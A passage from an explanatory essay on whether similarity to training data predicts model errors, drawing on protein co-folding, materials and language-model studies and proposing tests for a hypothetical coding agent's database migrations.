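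In *MIRAGE*, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues identify protein families as the axis that matters, while Broster and colleagues found sequence identity to be the least informative of the similarity measures they tried. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. Broster and colleagues measured closeness to training proteins and whether the ligand's position was correct. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues counted how many related structures exist and mainly measured binding strength. A protein with one close relative in the database is close to the training data but has few related structures. We can therefore infer little about other measures or other kinds of error from evidence that one measure predicts one kind of error.

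In a more direct example from the materials study, the same material was in effect closer to the training data for one model than for another. ALIGNN receives each element's properties, such as its row and column in the periodic table, so the properties of an element missing from the training data still lie between those of elements it has seen. LLM-Prop, a method based on a language model, receives elements as text. It did well on ordinary test data but was the worst of the five models in most tasks with a missing element, possibly because nothing in its input related the new symbol to familiar ones.

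Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, describe a theory of why this happens. It builds on a 2020 result by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A trained model's output for an input x equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections, one for each training example. The weight of a training example x′ at time t of training is

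K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if one nudged each parameter. The dot product is large when the parameter changes that alter the output for x′ also alter the output for x. Two inputs can be far apart in wording or pixels and still have a large K, or be close together and have a small one.

This suggests that the best axis is the model's own, K, but K is rarely practical as a novelty score. Computing it requires the model's gradients throughout training, which for a large language model involves billions of parameters and examples. A large K also means only that a training example influenced the answer, and that influence could make the answer worse. A developer can instead try several scores that take less computation and keep those that predict errors on held-out cases. For the coding agent, candidates include how similar the request is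 to those in training, how similar the repository is, and how many practice tasks used the same database.

### Low similarity without poor results

Text similarity can be low even when training helps a great deal. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, trained language models to choose among listed options, such as which team should handle a customer's complaint. They compared their evaluation questions with the 261,561 training questions using TF–IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The evaluation questions had a median similarity of 0.240 to their closest training question. For held-out training questions, the median was 0.555, or 0.440 after they excluded questions that shared a background text with another training question.

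A simple classifier distinguished evaluation questions from training questions with a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.82 between the two sets. Yet training raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, the largest model, from 79.6 to 89.0 on a scale that averages accuracy and the reliability of its stated probabilities. Geuter and colleagues caution that the differences in text do not explain why models do better or worse, or show that the evaluation questions need new skills.

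They did not test whether the less similar questions had more errors, so the result shows only that a large gain is possible even when the wording of the training and evaluation questions differs greatly on average, not that similarity is irrelevant. The same computer code also generated 599 of the 2,352 evaluation questions and 28,442 of the training questions, so the evaluation set was less unfamiliar than its wording suggests. Leaving those training questions out lowered the score by 1.8 points.

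The team could test the relationship by grouping the questions into bins by similarity and comparing each bin's score before and after training. The scores before training would control for difficulty. If scores rose as much on the least similar questions as on the most similar ones, TF–IDF similarity would be a poor guide to what the model learned.

In another case of this kind, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) trains models to answer questions surrounded by irrelevant material, and finds substantial gains on a benchmark whose questions have a cosine similarity of only 24.1% to the training questions. The paper treats this low similarity as evidence against contamination. Learning to ignore irrelevant material could help with questions on any subject, which would explain the gains despite the low similarity.

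### Distant inputs with familiar rules, and near inputs with new answers

A novelty score raises false alarms when a general rule works even for inputs far from the training data. In Runs N' Poses, the complex 7LY6 is only 4.6% similar to the training data, but every prediction from every model was correct. A general rule also works for the six-digit sums described earlier. False alarms take up review time and can lead a developer to collect data that the model does not need.

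Errors on inputs close to the training data are more dangerous because the novelty score is low, so users have no warning. The complex 7UY4 has a similarity of 90.2%, but four of the six models tested on it produced no correct prediction. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) cites studies in which researchers altered a protein's pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit. The models could still place the ligand where it had been in the training data. A mutation changes only a few letters of the protein's sequence, so most similarity measures would rate the altered protein as familiar.

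Agreement among repeated predictions can catch some of these errors. Broster and colleagues had each model generate 25 predictions per complex and measured the distance δ from each prediction to its three closest neighbours. Their score is

S = 1 − the average of min(δ, T)/T

where T is 2 ångströms, the largest error they accept in a correct prediction. S is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if none has another within T. It separated correct from wrong top predictions with an AUROC of 0.866, against 0.771 for similarity to the training data. When agreement was high but similarity low, 82% of the top predictions were correct. In the opposite case, only 31% were.

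Agreement measures a model's uncertainty, not how new an input is. The earlier critique of out-of-distribution detection rests on the same distinction. Agreement also misses errors that a model repeats every time, as it might with a memorised position. The coding agent could produce the same unsafe migration in all five runs because it had learned one standard procedure.

The company can look for such errors by editing requests that the agent already handles well. For example, it might take a request for a routine migration and add a sentence saying that another program still writes to the old table, so the usual order of steps would lose records. This sentence would barely change the request's embedding. If the failure rate rose from 10% to 40% on 200 edited requests (invented figures), the company would know that high similarity does not make a request safe, and that its tests need to vary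 the details that determine the right answer.
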